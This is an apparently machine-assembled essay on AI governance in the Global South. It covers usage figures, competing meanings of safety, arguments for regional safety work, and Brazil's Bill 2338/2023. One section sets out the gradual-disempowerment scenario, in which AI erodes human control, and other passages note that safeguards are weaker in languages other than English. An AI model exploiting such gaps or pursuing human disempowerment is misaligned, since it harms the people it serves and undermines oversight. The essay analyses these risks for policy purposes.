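# AI Governance and Civic Technology in the Global South: The Case for Regional Safety Work

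## What regional safety work means, and how the field came to be centred elsewhere

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. AI governance is the wider work of shaping how people build and use those systems, through laws, standards, institutions and everyday practice. For example, a hospital might require a doctor to confirm any diagnosis a program proposes. Both fields are concentrated in a few rich countries, near many of the companies that build the strongest models, but people use the systems almost everywhere. A clerk in Bogotá and a student in Nairobi can open the same chatbot as an engineer in San Francisco. Researchers and officials therefore have to ask who should study and govern the risks of AI in countries that use it but do not build the strongest models, a question that hardly came up ten years ago.

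Regional safety work is research, testing and rule-making that people carry out inside a region, for its own languages, institutions and problems. For example, a team in Asunción might check whether a chatbot still declines dangerous requests written in Guaraní, or a civil servant in Accra might draft the conditions a vendor must meet before a ministry buys its software. The alternative is to leave this work to AI developers and their home governments, and to adopt their tests and rules largely unchanged.

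### What the labels cover

The Global South means the countries of Latin America, Africa and much of Asia and Oceania. They are grouped by their weaker position in the world economy rather than by latitude, so the term includes India, which lies wholly north of the equator, but not Australia. Many writers now prefer "Global Majority", a near-synonym that stresses how many of the world's people live in these countries. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) reserve that term for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and where communities have a history of racialisation as minorities.

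The boundary of the Global Majority is vague. In *A new writing series*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Okolo (2025) counted India as the first Global Majority country to launch an AI safety institute. These institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and advise government on their risks. India launched its institute in January 2025, but Singapore had named one in May 2024, and Okolo's own list of Global Majority regions includes Southeast Asia. The claim seems to hold only if Singapore is excluded for being too rich.

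Countries that clearly belong to the Global South also have less in common than the label suggests. Income per person in Brazil is roughly four times India's and nearly five times Kenya's. India's government has issued digital identity numbers to more than a billion people, but Kenya's comparable scheme stalled in 2021, when the High Court found that the state had skipped a data-protection assessment that Kenyan law required. AI policy varies as much. Brazil's legislators have worked on a general AI law for years, while India's government published guidelines in 2025 and held off on such a law. Okolo and Raji describe a 2023 Kenyan bill that would create a national society for robotics and AI and introduce licences for the technology.

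According to the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, countries differ sharply in their ability to turn access to AI into jobs and better public services, and developing economies can gain most from cheap, task-specific "small AI" that suits local languages. The bank advises them against trying to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, such as the one behind the newest paid version of ChatGPT. This may well be sound economics, but if a country follows the advice and its people still use the big chatbots, it will keep depending on models that foreigners build and test.

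### Who uses AI

Microsoft regularly publishes estimates, by country, of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the reporting period. For the second quarter of 2026, the company's figures were 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to TeleSemana (2026), a Latin American telecoms news site. The table compares these with the first-quarter figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The remaining second-quarter figures come from *País aumenta uso de IA generativa y mantiene liderazgo en la región* (Murillo, 2026), a Costa Rican news report on the same data.

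| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Costa Rica | 28.5% | 29.7% |
| Colombia | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| Chile | 22.7% | 24.0% |
| Argentina | 21.9% | 23.4% |
| Mexico | 20.1% | 21.4% |
| Brazil | 19.1% | 20.2% |
| Honduras | 14.0% | 14.5% |

Costa Rica is above the Global North average, and most of the Latin American countries here are above the world average. India was at 17.6% in the first quarter and Kenya at 8.7%.

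Microsoft describes the gap in use between North and South as widening, and in percentage points it has grown from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 10.6 in the second half, 12.1 in early 2026 and 12.6 in the latest figures. But the ratio has barely changed, with Northern use staying between 1.75 and 1.79 times Southern use throughout.

The same percentages imply that more than two-thirds of all AI users live in the South. A Northern rate of 28.8% and a Southern rate of 16.2% average out at 18.8% only if about four-fifths of the world's working-age people live in the South. That is possible only if Microsoft counts China as part of the South, which is awkward because Chinese companies build very strong models. Without China, the South's share of users is still about half. The opening question therefore concerns a large share of AI users, possibly most of them.

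These numbers deserve some suspicion. Microsoft starts from telemetry, the usage data its own products send back, and adjusts it for each country's internet access, population and mix of devices. In the first-quarter table, twelve West African countries from Niger to Nigeria share one figure, 10.1%, and they also shared one figure in both earlier periods. That looks like a regional estimate rather than twelve measurements. Estimates for Kenya vary widely with the method. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports a survey in which 97.5% of Kenya's online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month, against 8.7% in another major report, which matches Microsoft's figure. Part of the gap arises because the survey leaves out the many Kenyans who are not online, but that can't explain an elevenfold difference. People who answer online surveys are probably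 also keener on technology than those who don't.

Access explains some of the North–South gap. In Microsoft's first-quarter data, 90.1% of people in the North use the internet, against 65.7% in the South, and 98.1% have electricity, against 88.9%. Among internet users, the rates of AI use are roughly 31% and 23%, much closer than the rates for the whole population. Language may explain some of the rest. In an earlier edition, the *AI Diffusion Report*, Microsoft found lower use in countries where low-resource languages dominate (languages with little text available for training models, however many people speak them), even after adjusting for income and internet access. One of its two examples, Malawi, is weak because its figures are identical to those of Angola, Madagascar and Mozambique in every period of the country table, so the data can hardly isolate an effect of Malawi's languages.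 The other example, Laos, has its own figure.

### Two meanings of safety

Okolo defines AI safety as research, strategies and policies to make systems reliable, in line with human values and free of serious harm. Almost everyone in the field could accept this definition, but they disagree about which harms should come first.

In the narrow sense, safety means preventing catastrophic harm from advanced systems. A chatbot that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium is a familiar product of that work. The wide sense also covers harm from systems already in use, including simple ones, such as benefits software that wrongly stops a pension.

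Frontier laboratories mostly organise their formal safety policies around the narrow sense of the term. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it chose three kinds of capability to track closely: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Staff test each new model for these capabilities, and if it crosses a threshold, the company commits to adding safeguards before release. The tests examine the model itself, out of concern for what it could enable anywhere in the world.

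Digital-rights groups in Latin America usually start with how a public institution treats a person. In 2019 police in Buenos Aires detained Guillermo Ibarrola for six days after the city's facial-recognition cameras flagged him as a robbery suspect. The error was in the official list of wanted people, which carried his identity number in place of the suspect's, and not in the face match. The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, a group that works on law and technology, sued the city, and in 2022 a judge ruled that the way the government had implemented the system was unconstitutional. For a group like this, safety means legal limits on surveillance, accurate records and someone to appeal to, though it is more likely to speak of "rights" and may not use the word "safety" at all.

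No capability test would have caught the Ibarrola error, because the model worked as intended. The Observatorio could not have used litigation to find out whether a new model helps amateurs make a pathogen, even though a pathogen would reach Argentina too. The two kinds of work need different skills and different access, but they sometimes overlap. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English but complies in another language is a problem under either definition.

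Civic technology is closer to the rights groups' end. It is software that helps citizens take part in public life or hold government to account, such as a site where residents report a broken street light and see whether the city has fixed it. People who build such tools learn how public databases work and where they go wrong, knowledge that was needed in the Ibarrola case.

Okolo argues that the dominant discussion of AI safety often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms that fall on marginalised communities now. This is a fair description of where the narrow field put its attention, but she offers no count of papers or funding to show how lopsided the whole field is. Research on present-day harm also has strong roots in the North. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, both working in the United States, tested commercial face-analysis systems on photographs of legislators from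 three African and three Nordic countries and found by far the most errors on darker-skinned women. The study came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two of the three companies whose systems it tested were American, while the third was Chinese.

### How the field grew up in a few cities

Research on safety in the narrow sense began in very few places. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley) in the United States in 2000. It soon turned to the danger that a machine much cleverer than people might pursue goals nobody wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers in 2014. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants through the Future of Life Institute,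 near Boston. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a San Francisco grantmaker that mostly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, later became the field's largest philanthropic funder.

DeepMind started in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, also in San Francisco, in 2021. These laboratories hired safety researchers and had the models those researchers wanted to study. Fellowships and mentors clustered around them, mainly in Berkeley, Oxford and London, so someone in Lima or Kampala usually needed good English, a visa and a plane ticket to join the field.

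Okolo and Raji find a similar concentration in AI as a whole. The United States has almost half of the world's data centres. Training a leading model already cost millions of dollars, and they cite a projection that it will cost a billion by 2027, which most research institutions in any country cannot afford. TeleSemana reports that even Latam-GPT, a language model that a Chilean centre is developing with partners across Latin America, runs on Microsoft's cloud. Okolo and Raji treat China as the notable exception to Western dominance, but it leads the world in AI patents, with 69.7% of them to the United States' 14.2%.

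They go on to argue that technical and regulatory power reinforce each other. Companies with the money and computers set standards that everyone else has to work with, skilled people go to work for them, and their home governments gain the most influence over the rules. The European Union doesn't fit this account well. It has few of the leading models, yet it has probably influenced AI law abroad more than anyone else, because companies want to sell to its several hundred million well-off consumers and other legislatures copy its texts. A country can therefore shape the rules without building the models, though a large, rich market helps.

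The field's tests have also spread to other regions. Okolo points out that two widely used test sets for language models, TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE, rely on knowledge of American law, politics and culture, and that AI companies have treated the American bar exam as a standard of ability. She proposes adding exams such as ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, and the West African school certificate. Most of these tests measure what a model knows rather than whether it is safe, so better ones would solve only part of the problem she describes.

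### How the summits spread the vocabulary

The word "frontier", which companies used for their own products, shows how the laboratories' terms reached governments. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. That September the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the start of November, little more than three months after the Forum was formed, the government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration about the particular risks of "frontier" AI. Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the signers.

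Britain turned the taskforce into an AI safety institute at the same summit, and the United States announced its own that week. Other governments followed, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 several agreed to link their institutes in an international network. The institutes' method was to get access to a model, ideally before release, test it for dangerous capabilities and report to ministers. That suits a government with expert staff and some influence over the developer. It is less clear how a small state with neither would use such an institute.

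Writing as the third summit met in Paris in February 2025, Okolo notes criticism of how hosts had chosen participants and of the narrow range of incomes among participating countries. She also finds it unclear whether the declarations had improved equity. The Bletchley signatures do little to resolve these concerns, since a government can sign a text without having had much say in the agenda.

By then the vocabulary was already shifting away from "safety". France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and chaired it jointly with India, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. India called the next one, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, weeks after India had launched a body with "safety" in its title, and in June the United States renamed its institute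 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

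## The arguments for regional safety work and the arguments against it

Ministers in countries such as Paraguay and Ghana have to decide whether to fund AI safety institutes. Advocates of regional work give five arguments for it: exposure, knowledge, fit, legitimacy and leverage. People can accept some of these and reject others. For example, a Guaraní speaker will find faults in an AI model that a Californian would miss, but Paraguay may still have no leverage over the company that has to fix them.

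### Exposure

AI systems fail in both the Global South and the Global North, but people in the South have less protection when this happens, so the same failure does them more harm. If prevention should go where harm is worst, safety work should be done there.

Evidence of weaker protection is easy to find. *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes how multinationals often keep their specialists in trustworthy AI at headquarters in the United States, while regional offices handle sales and local operations, so customers' complaints go to staff who can't act on them. Other people are harmed before a product reaches the market. Contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines review hundreds of items a day, some of them horrific, for AI companies, often with little or no counselling.

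Companies might also deliberately seek out countries with weak protection. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues), a report by young activists for the Paris summit, compares this with the toxic waste that rich countries shipped to poorer ones in the 1980s and 1990s, which led to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. The analogy is loose, because shipping waste abroad spares the country that sends it, while a company can sell the same chatbot in both countries. The comparison works better for risky trials, such as testing face recognition on crowds where a European regulator would stop the test.

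Lower use of AI in the South may weaken the argument about harms to users, such as being misled by a chatbot, but Microsoft's figures leave out people on whom somebody else uses AI. For example, the police in Buenos Aires could detain Guillermo Ibarrola whether or not he used AI himself.

The case for regional safety work is weakest when it infers where people should work from where harm falls. If a badly built dam floods a village downstream, the engineers who can fix it work at the dam. Similarly, a few companies and governments, nearly all in the United States, China and Europe, decide what the strongest AI models can do and when to release them. Anthony and colleagues also concede that similar harms hit marginalised people in rich countries. In the Netherlands, for example, the tax office, which used a risk-scoring algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud, many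 of them of migrant origin.

### Knowledge

Tanzania's government wanted AI tools to help it decide which roads to repair first. More than 95% of the country's roads are partially paved dirt roads, and the existing algorithms had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe. According to Anthony and colleagues, the government and its research partners had to label a Tanzanian dataset by hand and train an algorithm from scratch.

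The knowledge argument, which generalises from cases like this, is that some failures are visible only to people who know the language, the roads or the habits of a public office. Most AI companies employ few such people, so these failures go unnoticed unless someone with that knowledge tests the system. An algorithm that can't read a dirt road, as in the Tanzanian case, fails in a way that is obvious to everyone. Less obvious failures are more worrying. A chatbot might sound fluent in Quechua while giving dangerous medical advice, and researchers have found that safeguards are often weaker in languages other than English.

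A company could hire Quechua speakers itself, which would help and would probably cost less than a new institute. But the company would still choose which languages to test and whether to publish the results. The argument therefore supports testers who are both knowledgeable and independent, and a well-funded university group could do the job as well as a government body.

A "regional" tester's knowledge is harder to define. *LANAIS Latin American Network for AI Safety kick off*, the announcement of a network of safety groups, points to the region's shared languages, culture and history. But a Brazilian who speaks no Spanish would struggle in a Paraguayan pension office. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, Sequera Buzarquis, who writes for the Paraguayan digital-rights group TEDIC, counts more than 400 Indigenous languages in Latin America.

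The area that safety work should cover depends on the problem. One set of safety tests in Spanish could serve almost twenty countries, while a check on a pension database serves one. Tests in Guaraní would be useful in Paraguay and in parts of Argentina, Bolivia and Brazil. Sharing money and staff works well across Latin America, but the region is too broad a unit for finding out why a particular ministry's software fails.

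### Fit

A rule protects people only if someone can enforce it. Rules written for rich countries depend on regulators with trained staff, courts that work quickly, and companies that fear both. Many countries in the Global South have weaker enforcement, so a rule that works in Brussels may have no effect in Asunción. Sequera Buzarquis makes this point about Paraguay, and Okolo and Raji cite several critics who doubt that developing countries have the capacity to enforce European-style rules.

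If a law requires an independent audit of every high-risk system and the country has no auditors, a ministry could stop buying software, but it is more likely to have someone sign the form without a real audit.

Officials may use "local context" as an excuse for weak protection. At a public hearing in Paraguay's Congress, the technology ministry recommended trying regulatory sandboxes before passing any specific AI law. A sandbox is a controlled trial in which companies test products under relaxed rules. Sequera Buzarquis objects that such trials use real people's data without clear guarantees of what happens when something goes wrong. She draws on a study by Lucía Camacho, who found that sandboxes in Latin America and Europe include only generic references to fundamental rights. Camacho doesn't reject sandboxes but wants citizens to help design them.

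The same Paraguayan group argues both that imported rules fit badly and that governments abuse this argument. The two positions are compatible if a country keeps the right but changes how that right is enforced. For example, it could replace the audit with a duty on the vendor to publish error rates, and let anyone the system harms go to court. The state would have less to do, and the vendor's obligations would be only slightly lighter. Postponing the law until the trials are over would instead free the vendor from those obligations while citizens wait for protection.

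### Legitimacy

People who have to live under a rule should have a say in writing it. Governments and companies in the North make decisions that shape the AI products people use in the South, but Southern countries have had little say in those decisions. They should have more, and they need their own experts to make use of it.

The regional imbalance shows in a 2020 count, cited by Anthony and colleagues, of 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, 58% of which came from Europe and North America. Large Southern states can at least refuse to sign international agreements. *Decolonial AI* (2020) reports that India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to join the Osaka Track, a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit, because they did not see their interests reflected in it.

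Podar and colleagues argue that agreements made without the Global South will look neo-colonial and win less compliance. They cite the Global Compact for Migration, which several governments abandoned before its adoption in 2018. The episode shows that refusals hurt an agreement, but it is little evidence that excluding the South caused them, because the best-known refusals came from the United States, Australia and Hungary.

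Representation may also change little. Sequera Buzarquis says that organisers shut civil society groups out of the negotiations at both the Paris summit of 2025 and the New Delhi summit of 2026, so holding a summit in the South was not enough to get them in. A fair process also doesn't guarantee safe rules, because a hundred governments could legitimately agree on standards that don't require any company to change what it does.

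### Leverage

Some countries in the Global South are large enough to matter to both the United States and China without being aligned with either. Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa have long experience of bringing rival governments together, and a trusted go-between could help negotiate an AI agreement. Few people work on AI policy in such countries. An adviser who has contributed to several government consultations there says some drew fewer than ten public submissions. One more competent person might therefore make a real difference.

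Both halves of this argument are open to doubt. A broker between Washington and Beijing is useful only if both want a deal, and they can talk directly. A shortage of people working on safety makes an extra person more valuable only if somebody acts on the work. If a consultation has received only nine submissions, a tenth may carry weight, or others may have stayed away because the ministry doesn't read them.

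### Joining, building or reshaping

A survey of Latin American work on catastrophic AI risk, posted online in 2026, sorts the region's responses into three postures. The author's account of his career matches that of Egerton Neto, a Brazilian. According to Connected by Data's *Egerton Neto*, Neto managed Oxford's Programme on Democracy and Technology and was a founding member of the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research body.

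In one posture, which Neto calls "fitting in," a student in São Paulo might win a fellowship in Berkeley or London and work on the problems that people there already study. She gains strong models and senior colleagues, but her region benefits little unless she returns or keeps working with people at home. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI researchers move abroad.

Building in parallel means that a country acquires its own models, computers and institutes, on the theory that it can't shape what it doesn't own. But what a country owns is not always clear. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes companies that sell "sovereign" clouds and language models to governments, and cites a warning that these products can hide continued dependence on the United States. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, which seems more useful for planning.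 Peru, for example, could own its test data, employ its own testers and rent the rest.

Neto prefers reshaping, which he calls *antropofagia*, or cannibalism. Brazilian modernists of the 1920s used the word for devouring European culture and making something Brazilian out of it. The poet Oswald de Andrade summed up the idea in the line "Tupi or not Tupi", a pun on *Hamlet* and the name of an Indigenous people. In safety work, this could mean taking a Northern method, such as attacking a model with hostile prompts, and rebuilding it around Brazilian Portuguese and the prejudices Brazilians actually voice. Developers elsewhere might then learn from the results. But almost any adaptation can be called *antropofagia*, including a plain translation. Neto himself thinks the region's lawmakers have mostly imitated the European model and reshaped little of it.

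Two replies under the survey are more sceptical. A Brazilian who has worked on the impacts of AI for about three years finds the national debate so unfocused that it is hard to contribute without a very specific request. The other commenter, who has analysed early careers in Chile, says that people strongly prefer local projects but usually can't make a strong case for their impact, and thinks most of the best opportunities are in the United States, China, Britain and the European Union.

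### A comparison with invented numbers

Nobody has the figures that would settle this disagreement, but invented ones show what it depends on. Suppose a researcher in Santiago has two job offers, one in safety at a frontier laboratory in San Francisco and the other in Chile, testing software that determines who receives a public benefit.

Every number in the table is invented. The last column is the number of people at risk, multiplied by the chance that the work protects them and by the share of that protection that would be lost if she turned the job down. In the basic case, the laboratory's next candidate is 90% as good as she is, so 10% would be lost. The Chilean post has a 50% chance of staying empty if she turns it down.

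| Case | People at risk | Chance the work protects them | Share lost if she declines | People protected because of her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier post, basic case | 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 50 |
| Chilean post, basic case | 4,000 | 1 in 20 | 50% | 100 |
| Frontier post, weaker next candidate | 10 million | 1 in 20,000 | 30% | 150 |
| Frontier post, larger catastrophe | 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
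| Chilean post, findings that also help laboratories prevent the larger catastrophe | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 5,000 |

In the basic case, Chile is the better choice by two to one. If the laboratory's next candidate were only 70% as good as she is, San Francisco would be better, so a close comparison can depend on how easily each employer could replace her.

The size of the catastrophe matters far more. If the laboratory's work helps to protect a billion people rather than ten million, working in San Francisco does fifty times as much good as working in Chile, and Chile would be the better choice only if the next candidate were more than 99.8% as good. The answer therefore depends mainly on how many people she expects the frontier work to protect, and reasonable people's estimates differ by much more than a factor of a hundred.

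The last row of the table is the best case for Neto's view. If laboratories use what she finds in Chile to make their models safer everywhere, she needs only a fifth of the frontier post's chance of preventing the catastrophe to do as much good, because so much more of her work would go undone without her. Researchers could measure how widely regional findings are used, for example by counting how often a developer changes a model after a test in Portuguese.

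### Does talk of catastrophe displace present harms?

Critics of the catastrophic-risk field object to reasoning that can make four thousand real benefit claimants look trivial beside a billion hypothetical victims. They say it draws attention, money and legitimacy away from people whom AI already harms. The best-known critics are Timnit Gebru, co-author of the 2018 study of face-analysis systems, and the philosopher Émile Torres.

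"The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres in the journal *First Monday*, traces the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could do almost any intellectual work) to the Anglo-American eugenics movement. It argues that the people behind this drive harm marginalised groups and centralise power while using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping beliefs popular in Silicon Valley, including transhumanism and longtermism. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Even if the history is right, it can't establish the causal claim that talk of catastrophe reduces work on present harms.

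One version of the critique is specific to the Global South. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats the charge that wealthy groups in the North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It mentions Kenya, where misinformation campaigns were a problem before today's language models existed.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out a formal version of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. On this argument, such talk does so by fueling hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the debate, and turning companies' statements and politicians' bills towards the future. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that it has these effects. California's governor, for instance, signed several bills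 on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They add that the total attention paid to AI's risks need not be fixed, though they concede that some trade-offs are likely. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

Experiments support the same conclusion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The existential risk headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. In the second study, people who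 read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest study found no drop.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightened readers stop caring about bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they provide little evidence about institutions, because agendas, funding and regulatory attention may work differently from opinions. A newspaper reader can worry about two things at once, but a regulator with two AI specialists who sends both to a meeting on frontier models has nobody left to check the benefits software. Displacement is therefore most likely in small organisations with few funders, which are common in the South and were not covered by the experiments. Comparing grant records from before and after a funder took up catastrophic risk would test the critique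 more directly.

### Are dependency and disempowerment one process?

Neto takes the displacement critique seriously, but thinks that people who fear superintelligence and people who fear for their country's sovereignty partly share the same worry, over different time horizons. He connects the two through gradual disempowerment, a scenario in which humanity loses control of its future without any machine seizing power.

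*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. One reason is that people vote and choose what to buy. A less visible reason is that these systems need people. A state that relies on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks can't ignore them for long.

If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, competition pushes firms and governments to use it and rely less on people. Elections may continue, but rulers have less reason to heed the results. People's loss of economic influence also weakens their political influence, since companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying against measures to protect them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in the permanent disempowerment of humanity. They cite rentier states as a partial precedent, because these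 states live on revenue such as oil money and so depend less on their citizens.

Dependency theory is much older. Around 1950 the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that countries that export raw materials and import manufactured goods tend to fall behind, because their exports buy ever fewer imports. Later writers, including the future Brazilian president Fernando Henrique Cardoso, added that local elites often profit from this arrangement and help keep it going.

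Data colonialism is a related idea for the digital economy. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who popularised the term, compare companies' collection of data about everyday life with the colonial seizure of land and resources. Sequera Buzarquis similarly describes Latin America as a region that supplies data on a large scale and adopts technology designed elsewhere. The comparison has limits because data, unlike the silver taken from Potosí, can be copied, so a Bolivian company can still use the data an American company has collected if it can get access to them. The region does lose control of the data and a share of the profits.

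The concerns about dependency and disempowerment overlap most when applied to the state. Venezuela's governments relied largely on oil revenue for decades, and a government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would be similarly free to neglect its voters. Many Southern states collect little income tax from ordinary people, who often work informally, so the tie between governments and taxpayers that Kulveit and colleagues want to protect is already weaker there. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) examines what automated science and policy would mean for people who barely appear in data or in the formal economy.

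But dependency theory, unlike gradual disempowerment, describes an economy that still needs workers in poor countries. Colonial mines needed miners, and AI companies need the Kenyan contractors who review their worst material, which gives those contractors at least some bargaining power. Under gradual disempowerment they would lose that power, because nobody would need their work. Dependency theory also holds that rich countries gain at the expense of poor ones, whereas gradual disempowerment would eventually take control away from Californians as well.

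The remedies for dependency and disempowerment conflict. A dependency theorist might tell Brazil to build its own models and use them across industry and government. But Kulveit and colleagues list competition between states as one of the pressures on governments to hand work over to AI. A Brazilian model that replaced Brazilian civil servants would reduce the country's dependence on California and speed up disempowerment at home. Since a remedy for the first worry can make the second worse, the two are distinct. Neto's link between them therefore holds for one mechanism, rulers who stop needing the people they rule, but fails when a government has to choose a policy.

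Latin American history also bears on how likely the scenario is. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for showing societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People in dependent countries often fought back. Mexico, for example, nationalised its oil in 1938 after a long dispute between foreign companies and their workers. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those workers had power because they could stop oil production, and that a strike doesn't threaten an employer who doesn't need the strikers. So the precedent is reassuring only if AI leaves people with work that someone powerful still needs.

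An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), argues that the damage AI does now can make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. For example, if a faulty benefits algorithm destroys trust in a government, fewer people may follow that government's advice in the next pandemic. On that view, both camps have a reason to pay for the same audit in Lima, whatever they think about superintelligence.

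## Brazil's AI bill and the European model

Brazil is a good place to test the argument that imported rules fit badly, because it has spent years on a general AI law that borrows heavily from Europe. According to *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024), a briefing by the American law firm Covington, the drafters modelled Bill 2338/2023 on the European Union's AI Act. Brazil's Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. Two years later, the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, still has not voted on it.

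### How the European Union sorts AI by risk

Risk-based regulation sorts AI systems into levels of risk and attaches duties to each level. Under the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, the level depends mostly on what people use a system for. A program that ranks songs and one that ranks job applicants may share most of their code, but the second can keep someone from getting a job, so its maker has far more duties.

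The Act bans a short list of practices, such as manipulating people into seriously harming themselves. It classifies some other uses as high-risk, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. A company that sells a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show before the sale that it meets these requirements. The rules for chatbots and deepfakes are lighter and mainly require telling people that they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces almost no requirements.

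Sorting AI systems by use does not work for a model that can write poems, screen CVs and explain chemistry, so the EU wrote separate rules for general-purpose models. Their developers must document each model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice from 2025 assess risks that include loss of control over AI.

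### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules to other countries. Sometimes companies spread the rules themselves, because obeying the strictest rule everywhere is cheaper than making two versions of a product. In other cases, foreign legislators copy the text. Brazil's 2018 data-protection law, for example, closely follows the EU's.

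Market pressure to apply European rules worldwide is probably weaker for AI than for chemicals or cars, because a company can switch a feature off in one country and leave it on in another. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Brazilians who want European protections therefore can't rely on companies to extend them to Brazil, and need their own legislators to pass a law.

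### What the Senate passed

A commission of jurists spent a year on the first draft, which Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in 2023. Senator Eduardo Gomes then steered the bill through a special committee, which held thirteen public hearings and received nearly 200 amendments. His *Complementação de Voto* set out the near-final wording on 3 December 2024. He made two more cuts to win over the opposition, and the full Senate then approved it, according to the bill's official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023).

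Gomes's text bans systems meant to push people into harmful behaviour, systems that help produce child sexual abuse material, autonomous weapons, and illegitimate or disproportionate government scoring of citizens. It also bans live facial recognition in public places, with four exceptions. Police may use it to investigate a crime with a judge's permission, to find victims and missing people or avert grave threats, to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, and to recapture fugitives or carry out arrest warrants.

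The exception for warrants would allow cameras that search for people on a wanted list, like those that flagged Guillermo Ibarrola in Buenos Aires. The bill requires an official to review the algorithm's result, but that might not have helped him, because the mistake was in the list.

The bill contradicts itself on predicting crime. It bans systems that assess people's traits or past behaviour to estimate their risk of offending. But its list of high-risk uses, which are legal if the operator meets certain duties, includes predicting offences from profiles of individuals. The EU has a similar pair of clauses, but it bans such predictions only when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. The Brazilian ban has no such limit, so police could cite the high-risk list to defend a system that critics say is banned.

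The bill lists twelve high-risk uses, and regulators can add more. Most resemble those in the EU's AI Act, including hiring, student selection, access to essential services and benefits, emergency calls, courts, medical diagnosis and border control. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, whoever develops or deploys it must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which covers the system's likely effects on fundamental rights and measures to reduce the harm. The conclusions are public, apart from trade secrets. A public body must stop using a system if it can't eliminate or substantially reduce the risks identified in an assessment.

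Under the bill, everyone affected by an AI system has a right to know that they are dealing with one, to privacy and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. If the system is high-risk, they can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for a human to review it. For example, a woman whose benefit application an algorithm rejects could find out why and ask an official to review the decision. The right to human review is limited by context and the state of the technology.

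The supervisory system is less centralised than the jurists wanted. Regulators for health, telecoms, aviation, banking and other areas would enforce the law in their own sectors. The national data-protection authority (ANPD) would coordinate them and cover any activity that has no regulator of its own. This uses expertise that Brazil already has, but general-purpose models are used across sectors and have no dedicated regulator, so much of the hardest work may fall to the ANPD.

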